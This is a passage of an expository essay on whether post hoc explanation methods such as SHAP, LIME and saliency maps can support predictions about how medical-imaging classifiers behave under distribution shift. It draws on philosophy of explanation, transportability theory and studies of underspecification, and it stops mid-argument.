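# Whether post hoc explanations can support claims about how a model will behave once deployed

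## Post hoc explanations, validation data and distribution shift

A post hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of why a machine-learning model gives its outputs. It can come from a separate method or from the model itself. One example is a coloured overlay on a chest X-ray that marks the pixels with the most influence on a diagnosis of pneumonia. Developers usually compute such explanations on data they already have, but hospitals and regulators want to know how the model will behave on future patients. Whether explanations can support forward-looking claims about the model's behaviour depends partly on what the explanation methods measure and partly on how the developers' data relate to the data the model receives once deployed.

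### How developers train and check a classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a category, such as cancer or no cancer for a mammogram. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect examples for which they know the right answer (the label), run the model on them, measure the error and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce it. A model with enough weights can score very well on these examples by memorising them, so a high score is weak evidence of how it will perform on other examples.

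Developers therefore hold some data back. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes the usual split into training, validation and test sets. Developers use the training set to fit the model's weights. They evaluate the model on the validation set during training to follow progress and catch overfitting, where the model keeps improving on its training examples but not on other data. They use the test set only after training, to estimate performance on unseen cases. If they use it repeatedly, the estimate becomes too optimistic, because they start to favour versions of the model that happen to suit that set. Both held-back sets are validation data in the broad sense of labelled examples kept out of training and used to check a model.

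Testing a model on held-back examples works like an opinion poll. Suppose the *n* examples are independent draws from some source, and the model gets a fraction *p* of them right. Then *p* estimates the model's accuracy on everything else from that source, with a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90% accuracy on 1,000 cases, that is just under one percentage point. The calculation gives no estimate for any other source. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) state in *Explanation Shift* that theory lets developers forecast a model's quality on unseen data provided that those data come from the same distribution as its training and evaluation data. (A distribution is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and labels turn up.) Data that meet this condition are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution. Castro and colleagues warn that the condition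 often fails in clinical use.

### Two meanings of "validation"

Device regulators use the word "validation" for something more demanding than a check on held-back data. In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes that AI developers often use the word for tuning a model during development. The FDA instead cites the regulatory definition, "confirmation by examination and provision of objective evidence" that a product can consistently meet the requirements of a specific intended use. It asks manufacturers not to use the word in the tuning sense in their applications.

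The confusion is common in published research too. For *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020) read 201 papers on deep learning (the training of large neural networks) for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them "validation" meant tuning alone, in 74 it meant testing the finished model, and in nine it meant both. About a third of the papers had no held-out test data, so when a paper reports that a model "was validated", the figure it gives may come from the tuning stage. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) wrote that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model" and replaced "validation" with "evaluation".

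The term "external validation" has a more settled meaning. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* defines it as a check on an independent data set, usually from a separate group of patients, another region or another facility. A random subset of the developer's own data does not qualify, even if it was held out of training.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to train and check a model and the data the model receives in use. If *X* is the input and *Y* is the correct label, their joint distribution equals both P(*X*)P(*Y*|*X*) and P(*Y*)P(*X*|*Y*). The main kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors of these products.

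A covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(*X*), that leaves the right answer for any given input, P(*Y*|*X*), unchanged. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as its usual causes in medicine. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a breast cancer detector on images from one manufacturer's machine. They used images from the same machine to set its decision threshold at the point where sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) equalled specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared). On another manufacturer's machine, the model still ranked cancers above healthy cases well, but its scores had drifted relative to the threshold. Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one,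 was 0.295. Realigning the scores, without any new labels, raised it to 0.651. The comparison does not isolate the effect of hardware, because the first machine's images came from the UK and the second's from Hungary. Castro and colleagues would separate the two causes as "acquisition shift" and "population shift".

Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is: P(*Y*) moves, while diseased and healthy patients each look as they did before. Its effect falls mainly on the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct. If the disease has frequency π, this value is

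$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition to detect early cancerous growths in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. About 12% of the test images showed such growths. With the threshold set to catch 90% of them, the winning model's alarms were right 32% of the time. The organisers then resampled the same images to one diseased case per hundred normal ones, closer to what doctors see in routine surveillance, and the figure for the unchanged model fell to 3.5%. The lower frequency of growths accounts for nearly all of this drop. The 32% figure implies that the model raised a false alarm on about 27% of normal images, and at the same false alarm rate, with one diseased case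 per hundred normal ones, about 3.3% of its alarms would be right.

In a concept shift, P(*Y*|*X*) itself changes, so the same input now calls for a different answer. The standard medical example is the records company Epic's widely used alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had altered the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before and three weeks after a health system's first COVID-19 case. The study did not measure accuracy, and hospitals had cancelled planned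 operations, which left them with sicker patients. The rise is therefore consistent with a concept shift, but also with a model that was working correctly on sicker patients.

Real deployments tend to combine several kinds of shift. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model built on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men and then used with ordinary scanners on an older population. Image quality and age change together, and the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk. Identifying the shifts matters because their remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that lightly recalibrating a model's outputs often repairs a prevalence shift but can do serious damage if the real cause is a change in the images.

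### The families of post hoc explanation

Explanation methods differ in the access they require and in their scope. Some use only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outsider with query access can run them. Others need the weights or the internal activations (the intermediate values that the network computes before its output). A local explanation covers one output, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across a whole data set. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) classifies the common methods by access and scope, and the table extends this scheme to newer families.

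| Family | What it takes as input | Access to the model | Usual scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One input and altered copies of it | Inputs and outputs only | Local |
| SHAP | One input and a reference data set | Inputs and outputs only; faster variants read the model's structure | Local |
| Saliency maps, integrated gradients | One input, plus a baseline input for integrated gradients | Weights | Local |
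| Concept methods | Examples of a concept and inputs of one class | Weights and activations | Global |
| Training-example rankings | One output and the training set | Usually weights | Local |
| Surrogate models | A data set and the model's outputs on it | Inputs and outputs only | Global |
| Circuits | Inputs that bring out one behaviour | Weights and activations | One behaviour |
| A language model's own account | The prompt and often the answer | Text output only | Local |

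The first three rows are feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input for its contribution to the output. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, with patches of an image greyed out or words deleted, and records the model's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the coefficients as the scores.

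SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For a model *f* with *p* features, the score of feature *j* averages over every subset *T* of the other features:

$$S_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{j\})-v(T)\big]$$

Here *N* is the full set of features, and *v*(*T*) is the model's average output when the features in *T* take this patient's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference data. The scores add up to the model's output for this patient minus its average output. In a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the patient's value and the reference mean. A SHAP score therefore depends on the reference population as well as the model.

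Saliency maps use the gradient, the rate at which the output would change if one pixel changed slightly. A gradient holds only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and it can be close to zero for a pixel that matters a great deal, once the model is already confident. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline *x*′, often a black image, to the real input *x*:

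$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Another baseline gives another explanation of the same output.

Concept methods explain a model's outputs in terms of concepts a person can name, rather than pixels. In TCAV, the best-known of them, the user supplies images that show a concept, such as stripes, and random images that do not. The method finds the direction in the network's activations that separates the two sets, then measures how often a small step in that direction raises the score for a class such as "zebra". Training-example rankings estimate how an output would have changed had the model never seen a given training example. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, trained to reproduce the complex model's outputs. Circuit research looks for the small part of a network's internal computation that produces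 a given behaviour, typically by switching components off and observing what changes. Some researchers hope to use these circuits to predict behaviour on new inputs. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, 2025) argues that methods attributing behaviour to features, training data and internal components use much the same techniques (perturbations, gradients, linear approximations) and differ mainly in what they attribute the behaviour to.

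A language model's own explanation differs from all of these. When asked why it gave an answer, the model generates more text by the same process that generated the answer, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

Developers often average local explanations to get a global one, for example by ranking features by their mean SHAP score over the validation data. The resulting summary depends on the data as much as on the model. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the model adds two numbers. In the training data, the first number lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2; in the new data, the ranges are swapped. The model's outputs have the same distribution as before, but the first number's average contribution, measured against the training means, rises from 0 to +1, and the second's falls from 0 to −1.

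### Faithfulness, and models that need no explanation

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. Researchers test it in several ways, such as deleting the highest-scoring pixels to see whether the output collapses, retraining the model without those pixels, or scrambling the weights to check that the explanation changes. Each test involves choices, such as what to put in place of a deleted pixel. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) rewrites a range of these tests in one formal scheme and concludes that "faithfulness" refers to a common but incompletely specified relation between explanation and behaviour. Two tests can therefore give different results for the same explanation without either being mistaken.

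Even a faithful explanation may mislead a reader about a disease. Suppose one blood measurement is the sum of a disease signal and an error from the laboratory machine, and a second measurement records only the error. The best model subtracts the second from the first. A faithful attribution therefore gives the second measurement a high score, although that measurement is unrelated to the disease. *Position: XAI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* reviews results in which popular methods systematically credit such features, which are independent of the prediction target, and concludes that explainable AI in its current form is unfit for quality control.

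Some models avoid the problem of faithfulness because people can read them directly. A linear formula with a few terms, a short list of if-then rules or a points score for heart risk is its own explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of post hoc attribution methods, classes linear models, decision lists and rule sets as inherently interpretable and excludes them or treats them only briefly. Readable models can still perform worse when the data shift. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that performance dropped when a model built to be interpretable moved to other institutions, and that the other models in the comparison had similar drops. The sites differed in patients' ages and differed greatly in how many of the masses were cancer. Cancer accounted for 36 of 78 masses in the test set from Duke, the original site,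 27 of 103 at Emory University, and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

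## What a claim about future behaviour says, and what an explanation would have to show

Someone can know how a model works without knowing how well it will do elsewhere, as the breast-mass model shows. How much more they need to know depends on what they are trying to predict.

### Four grades of claim

Claims about future behaviour differ in how much of the future they cover. The narrowest is that a model will fail under a named condition, for example that a pneumonia detector will miss most cases when the image comes from a portable machine. It is harder to show that a named change, such as a switch to a new brand of scanner, will leave the model unaffected, because that claim covers every image the new scanners could produce and one kind of exception refutes it. Predicting a figure, such as "accuracy at the new hospital will be about 90%", is harder still, because the figure depends on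 the patients and machines there as well as on the model. The broadest claim is that the model will be safe wherever people use it, including in hospitals that nobody has described and on images that nobody has collected.

The order reflects how much evidence each claim usually needs, but a more demanding claim does not always imply a less demanding one. For example, a model may keep its 90% accuracy at a new site even though the new scanners change its answers on many images, if the changes produce as many new correct answers as new errors.

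Some interpretability researchers aim to support claims near the top of this scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that accurately predicting a model's behaviour in new situations is difficult, "arguably impossible", without understanding its internals. One hope it describes is that such research could support the claim that a model contains no mechanism that would make it deliberately behave badly. It also discusses proving mathematically that a system will have a desired property on any input from a given distribution, which it says is well beyond current methods for large, general systems. Even such a proof would not establish that a model is "safe wherever used", because it would cover only the specified distribution.

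### Four premises

To get from an explanation to a claim about a model's accuracy on new data, one needs four premises:

1. Faithfulness: the explanation correctly describes how the model computes its outputs on the data examined.
2. Completeness: it names everything that matters to the output.
3. Stable computation: the model will compute its outputs in the same way on new inputs.
4. Tracking: the features it relies on will still go with the right answer there.

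Developers usually run the faithfulness tests described earlier on validation data, so the results hold for those data.

Completeness is harder to establish because it means that nothing else affects the output. Explanations short enough for people to understand leave things out. Developers can hold the named features fixed, vary everything else and see whether the output changes. They can also train a small model on the named features alone and measure how often its outputs match the original model's. If they match on 99% of the validation images, the other 1% may be noise, or they may come from a group of patients for whom the original model follows a different rule, and that group could be much larger at the next hospital.

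Evidence that a model's computation is stable has to come from inputs unlike the validation data. Developers can alter images to imitate another scanner, or collect unlabelled images from the new site and compute the explanations again. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that if the Shapley values have not changed, neither have the model's outputs, because the values for each input add up to its output (less a fixed average). The converse is false. In the adding model described earlier, the scores changed while the distribution of outputs stayed the same. Developers can also decide in advance which changes an explanation should withstand. The method in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) fits explanations that hold across a set of perturbations, but the researchers chose that set to match their intuition about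 likely shifts, and the method gives no assurance if the real shift lies outside it.

Whether a feature tracks cancer at a new hospital depends on medicine and hospital practice, so evidence about the model does not help answer this question. A pathologist may know why a lesion is associated with cancer at any hospital, and a records clerk may know whether a code printed on the image means anything. Labelled data from the new hospital would also settle the question.

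The four grades of claim need these premises to different degrees.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The model will fail under a named condition | Faithfulness and stable computation for the feature in question; enough completeness to rule out a back-up feature; knowledge that tracking breaks down under that condition |
| A named change will not affect it | Faithfulness, completeness and stable computation across the whole range of the change; tracking too, if the claim concerns accuracy and not just outputs |
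| Its accuracy at a new site will be about *x* | All four, plus figures for how often each kind of case occurs there and how often the model gets it right |
| It will be safe wherever people use it | All four at every site and for every input, plus an account of which errors cause harm |

A claim that a model will fail is the easiest to support, partly because it requires that a cue the model relies on does not track the correct answer in deployment, which is often easy to check. For example, a phone call may be enough to learn that another hospital prints different codes on its images.

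### Three X-ray classifiers

An invented example shows how one premise can hold while another fails. Three classifiers for chest X-rays each score 95% on validation data from one hospital with one type of scanner. Classifier A looks for a lesion and correctly classifies 95% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones. Classifier B ignores the lesion and reads a tag in the corner of the image, which agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time, perhaps because the hospital sends its sicker patients to a particular ward. Classifier C behaves exactly like A on images from that type of scanner but labels all other images "healthy".

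A second hospital now buys all three. Its scanners are new, half its patients are ill, and its tags carry no information about the diagnosis. A scores 95% again. B scores 50%, because a patient is as likely to be ill as healthy whichever tag the image carries. C also scores 50%, because it is right about every healthy patient and misses every ill one.

| Classifier | What it relies on | Validation data | New hospital | Premise that fails |
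|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The lesion | 95% | 95% | None |
| B | The hospital tag | 95% | 50% | Tracking |
| C | The lesion on familiar scanners, nothing on others | 95% | 50% | Stable computation |

A faithful explanation distinguishes A from B. A heat map would highlight the lesion for A and the tag for B. Anyone who also knew that the second hospital's tags were uninformative could predict B's 50% accuracy there before the hospital had scanned any patients, because B's accuracy is the rate at which the tag agrees with the diagnosis. If the tags at a third hospital agreed 70% of the time, B would score 70%. The explanation provides no such figure for A, whose 95% comes from the validation test, but it adds a reason to expect that accuracy to carry over.

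An explanation based only on behaviour on the validation images cannot distinguish A from C. The two models give the same output for the same reason on each of those images, so their heat maps, SHAP summaries and surrogate trees match, and all are faithful. LIME's altered copies of the images would help only if one happened to resemble an image from a new scanner. A method that analyses the weights might find C's unused branch, but only if it examined parts of the network that the validation images don't activate. Training on one type of scanner gives no reason to prefer A to C, since both fit the data equally well.

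A few images from a new scanner might not reveal the problem. If 10 of 1,000 validation images came from that scanner, and half of those 10 were from ill patients, C's expected score would be 94.55%. This is less than half a point below A's, a gap smaller than the standard error of about 0.7 points. Anyone who looked at a heat map for any one of the 10 would see that C was not using the lesion.

Once images arrive from the second hospital, attributions computed on them expose C, even without labels, because the lesion's score falls to zero. Attributions no longer help with B, which reads the tag just as it did before. C is an extreme case. Real models are more likely to lose only some of their accuracy on an unfamiliar machine, but that raises the same difficulty.

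### Whether every explanation is a potential prediction

Hempel and Oppenheim's *The Logic of Explanation* (1948) is the classic statement of the idea that a good explanation is already a prediction. On their account, to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from general laws and statements of the prior conditions. The laws must be necessary to the deduction, and the premises must be testable and true. In one of their examples, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water drops before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first and the mercury then expands more. Anyone who knew the laws and the conditions could have forecast the drop. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction differ only in whether one already knows of the event when making the deduction, and an explanation that could not have served as a prediction is "not fully adequate".

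They recognised that many everyday explanations fall short of this. People say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that fact alone, because the statement contains no laws and too few of the conditions. Similarly, a heat map for a single X-ray identifies a condition (these pixels were influential) but gives no rule for other images. Someone has to supply the rule by generalising, for instance to "the model answers 'ill' whenever there is a lesion".

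For classifier C, that generalisation fits the validation images but is false. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that if later evidence overturns a well-supported account, that account was never a correct explanation. This protects their thesis, because a correct explanation then does support predictions. But it makes the thesis less useful to a hospital, which cannot tell from the validation data whether its explanation is correct.

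Later philosophers attacked the thesis from both directions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* collects the standard counterexamples. Some are sound deductions that do not explain their conclusions. One can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. One can also deduce that a man who regularly takes birth control pills will not become pregnant, and that table salt a witch has touched with her wand will dissolve in water, but the pills and the wand are irrelevant to those outcomes.

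Other counterexamples are explanations that could not have predicted anything. In Michael Scriven's example, a knee hitting a desk explains why an inkwell tipped over, although the explanation states no law. Hempel replied that the word "caused" tacitly refers to one. Wesley Salmon went further and denied that an explanation has to make its outcome likely. Suppose a patient with a streptococcus infection that is not resistant to penicillin has a 20% chance of a quick recovery after treatment. On Salmon's account, the treatment and the type of infection explain a quick recovery if it happens and equally explain its absence if it does not, so nobody could have used the explanation to predict which would happen.

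People can predict a model's behaviour without being able to explain it, as they often do when they rely on a good test score. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares a black-box model to an oracle, which people can trust only for "extrinsic" reasons such as its past accuracy. Researchers who study a model's mechanisms instead want reasons for trust that come from the content of an explanation.

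A trained classifier fits Hempel and Oppenheim's scheme unusually well in one respect, because its fixed weights determine its output for every possible image and so act as a complete set of laws. Anyone who has an image can get the model's answer by running it, without an explanation. An explanation could help predict how the model will answer on images that nobody has yet collected, and whether its answers will be right.

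### How far a generalisation holds

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, argues that a generalisation need not be a law to explain something, but it must be invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold if certain things changed. The most important changes are interventions, which alter one variable without affecting the outcome by any other route. A falling barometer reading goes with storms because low atmospheric pressure causes both. If someone fixes the dial at a random reading, the reading no longer goes with the weather, so it does not explain the storm. The ideal gas law still holds under interventions of this kind, so it can be used to work out the pressure a gas would have had at another temperature or volume. For Woodward, a generalisation explains an outcome by showing what would have happened if things had been different.

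Invariance comes in degrees, and each generalisation has a "domain of invariance", the range of changes over which it holds. This idea describes classifier C more naturally than Hempel and Oppenheim's account does. On the familiar scanners, adding or removing a lesion changes C's answer, so the lesion explains the answer within that domain. The error is to apply the explanation outside it.

Classifier B involves two generalisations, one linking the tag to B's answer and one linking the tag to the illness. The first is invariant because swapping the tag changes the answer. The second is a correlation like that between a barometer and a storm, because swapping the tag has no effect on the illness. Stable computation concerns the first generalisation and tracking concerns the second, so experiments on the model can support the first without testing the second.

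A feature can be a good basis for diagnosis without causing the disease. A lesion, for example, is a sign of a disease and usually not its cause. Similarly, a barometer forecasts storms well because its dial responds to air pressure, but it misleads if someone carries it up a mountain without adjusting it for altitude. Tracking requires only that the link survive the changes that actually occur between hospitals. Woodward points out that any generalisation survives some background changes. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket one day were dimes, that would have been true wherever Mars was. A developer's statement that a model is "robust" therefore means little unless we know which changes the developer tried and whether any of them could have mattered.

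A network can also contain something that, like a barometer, predicts an outcome without causing it. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used synthetic tasks to study attention patterns, which record how much weight a network gives to each part of its input while processing the others. The patterns on familiar data predicted which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar data. But in one task, disabling the patterns left the behaviour on unfamiliar data unchanged, so they were not part of what produced it. For that task, an account that cited the patterns would predict the behaviour but, by Woodward's standard, would not explain it.

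### The extrapolator's circle

Scientists who test chemicals on rats to learn about people have a similar problem, which the philosopher Daniel Steel examined in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) and called the extrapolator's circle. As Trott recounts in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, extrapolation is worthwhile only when scientists cannot study the target directly. But to show that rats are a suitable guide to people, they seem to need to know already how the chemical acts in people, which would make the rats unnecessary.

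A hospital that wants to rely on a developer's explanation can face the same circular problem. To know that the explanation applies to its own patients, the hospital has to check how the model behaves on them. If it has enough labelled images to check thoroughly, it can measure the model's accuracy directly, and the explanation adds little to the forecast.

*Models and mechanisms* describes Steel's solution for animal experiments, comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. Ideally these are late stages that any effect has to pass through. Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mould that cause cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Liver cancer was also more common in people exposed to aflatoxins, but many of those people had hepatitis B, another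 major cause. Researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to the effect on humans without giving people the poison.

Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of Steel's book, sets out the theorem behind the method. If the chemical causes cancer in rats through a mechanism with no opposing effects, then it is a positive cause in humans exactly when some humans have the mechanism in undisrupted form. This establishes that the chemical raises the risk in people, but not by how much. For a classifier, a similar argument could therefore support a claim of failure more readily than it could support an accuracy figure. Russo also objects that several mechanisms can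 produce the same probabilities, so knowing that a cause operates in the target does not show how it operates there.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, doubts that the method helps with forecasts. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and some had developed cancer, so the task was to decide whether the poison had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Predictive extrapolation concerns an intervention that has not yet happened in the target population. The relevant parts of a mechanism often become visible only when people respond to the intervention, so there may be nothing to compare beforehand, at least in the quantitative observational data that economists prefer. Claims made before deployment about how a model will behave afterwards are predictive.

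The objection is weaker for classifiers than for economic policies. A government cannot observe how people respond to a policy without introducing it, but a hospital can run a classifier on stored images without acting on its outputs. The weights are also the same at both hospitals, whereas a rat's liver differs from a human's. The remaining uncertainty is about which parts of the network the new images will activate, and unlabelled images are enough to investigate that.

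Checking for tracking still requires labels or local knowledge. The circularity is therefore less of a problem when partial checks are easier than a full test, such as when confirming the diagnosis takes a biopsy or months of follow-up. If the explanation of classifier B is faithful, the classifier's accuracy at the new hospital depends only on whether the tags mean anything there, which someone in the records office can answer.

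*External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?* (2022) disputes the need to escape the circle. It argues that the conditions for a good predictive inference to a new population are already known, that some of these inferences are deductive, and that Steel's demand is therefore misplaced for them. The four-premise argument could also be made deductive, but the hospital would still have to find out whether stable computation and tracking held for its own patients, and the circle arises at that step.

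### When a finding carries over to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014) sets out formally which assumptions justify applying a finding from one setting to another. It defines transportability as a licence to apply causal effects from an experiment in one population to another population where researchers can only observe. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the literature mostly lists "threats" to generalisation, such as a different age mix, and seldom states the assumptions that would justify it. They think this is because citing threats makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism.

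Their first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at a given age in both cities, one can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here *do*(*x*) means that researchers assign the treatment *x* rather than observe who takes it. The outcome is *y*, age is *z*, and the asterisk marks New York.

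Now suppose *z* is language skill, which does not affect the outcome but is correlated with age, and that nobody has recorded age. If language skill differs between the cities because New Yorkers acquire it earlier, and the cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without adjustment. If it differs because New Yorkers are older, the result may need adjusting. The recorded data can be identical in both cases, so no amount of it will show whether an adjustment is needed. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

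They record the necessary assumptions in a selection diagram. This is an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a marker pointing at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. An unmarked variable is assumed to have the same mechanism in both.

Pearl and Bareinboim are concerned with the effects of treatments, but their approach also clarifies what an explanation adds to a forecast of accuracy. In the X-ray example, the lesion has no marker because the disease produces it by the same biology at both hospitals, while the tag has one because it depends on each hospital's routines. The diagram alone is not enough to forecast a classifier's accuracy, because it does not show which of the two features the classifier uses. A faithful and complete explanation supplies that information. As long as each classifier's computation stays stable, the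 diagram and the explanation together imply that A's success rates among ill and healthy patients should carry over and that B's will have to be measured again.

Reweighting fails for classifier C because the validation data contain no images from new scanners. To estimate accuracy by reweighting, an analyst multiplies the model's accuracy on each type of scanner by that type's share of the new hospital's images and adds the results. If a fifth of the images came from new scanners and half the patients were ill, C's accuracy would be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. The validation data provide no estimate of the 50%, and an analyst who assumed that C did equally well on both types would forecast 95%.

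As Khosrowi describes, reweighting corrects only for differences in how common each type of case is. Populations can also differ in how strongly one variable affects another, and in whether a causal connection exists at all. In one of Khosrowi's examples, extra tuition might increase the benefit of schooling in one place and reduce it in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need it. Adjusting for the number of pupils with extra tuition would then push the forecast in the wrong direction.

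Pearl and Bareinboim note that, in the extreme case, one could attach a marker to every variable, which would mean there was no reason to think the two populations share any mechanism. Nothing learned in one would then carry over to the other. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that a model will be safe wherever people use it, because the claim doesn't specify a second population, and without one nobody can say which markers the diagram should leave out.

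## Why models that look alike on validation data can differ in deployment

Ordinary training produces models that perform equally well on validation data but differently elsewhere. A classifier that works on familiar scanners and fails on all others is an invented, extreme example. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Such a procedure resembles a system with more unknowns than equations, where many solutions fit and the equations don't determine which one to choose. An explanation helps with this problem only if it contains information about the model that the validation score lacks.

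### Models that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They compared how much the copies' scores varied on ordinary held-out data and on stress tests, which use data chosen to differ from the training data in a way that matters in practice. More variation on the stress tests suggests that the training data did not fully determine what the model learned. If the data had simply favored the wrong feature, all the copies should have had the same weakness.

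In one case, researchers made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. Their AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one) varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference in spread was still unlikely to be due to chance after accounting for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted risk and actual frequency of disease) on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed markedly on the new one.

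The evidence from dermatology is weaker. Ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For type IV, a fairly dark type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale (798 images), sampling noise was unlikely to explain the extra variation (p = 0.03), but for type II it was a plausible explanation (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory.

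Fifty copies of a standard image classifier averaged 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original photographs was at best weakly related to its accuracy on the degraded images, so choosing the copy with the best validation score would not reliably have picked out the most robust one.

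Even on ordinary data, two of these copies typically gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test photographs, despite their equal accuracy. An explanation computed on validation data might therefore reveal differences that the accuracy figure does not show, though D'Amour and colleagues did not test this. Their results do imply that an explanation of one copy cannot be applied to another, even when the code and training data are the same, so a developer who retrains a model has to explain it again.

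Random seeds also affect claims that one model is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that 86% of medical image classification papers had more than a 5% chance of falsely claiming an improvement. That estimate left out variation between seeds. Including it raises the amount of evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

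### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot tell apart

Feature attributions describe how a model reaches an answer, but they may not supply the missing information for some important questions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they may provide no information about what a model would do if one feature moved some distance from its present value while the others stayed the same. For example, they may not show whether a patient's predicted risk would rise or fall if their blood pressure were higher, or whether the output would change at all if the watermark on an X-ray were different.

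The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the reference data. This property is unrelated to the completeness premise. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ), feature *j* gets the same score as it would if the model were *f*ⱼ alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients if the model meets mild smoothness conditions.

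To see how the proof works, suppose a model's risk score depends on a single blood measurement, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the reference patients are spread evenly over that range. A patient's value is 0, and a doctor wants to know how the score would change if that value rose or fell by up to 0.2. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 0 minus its average output over the reference patients.

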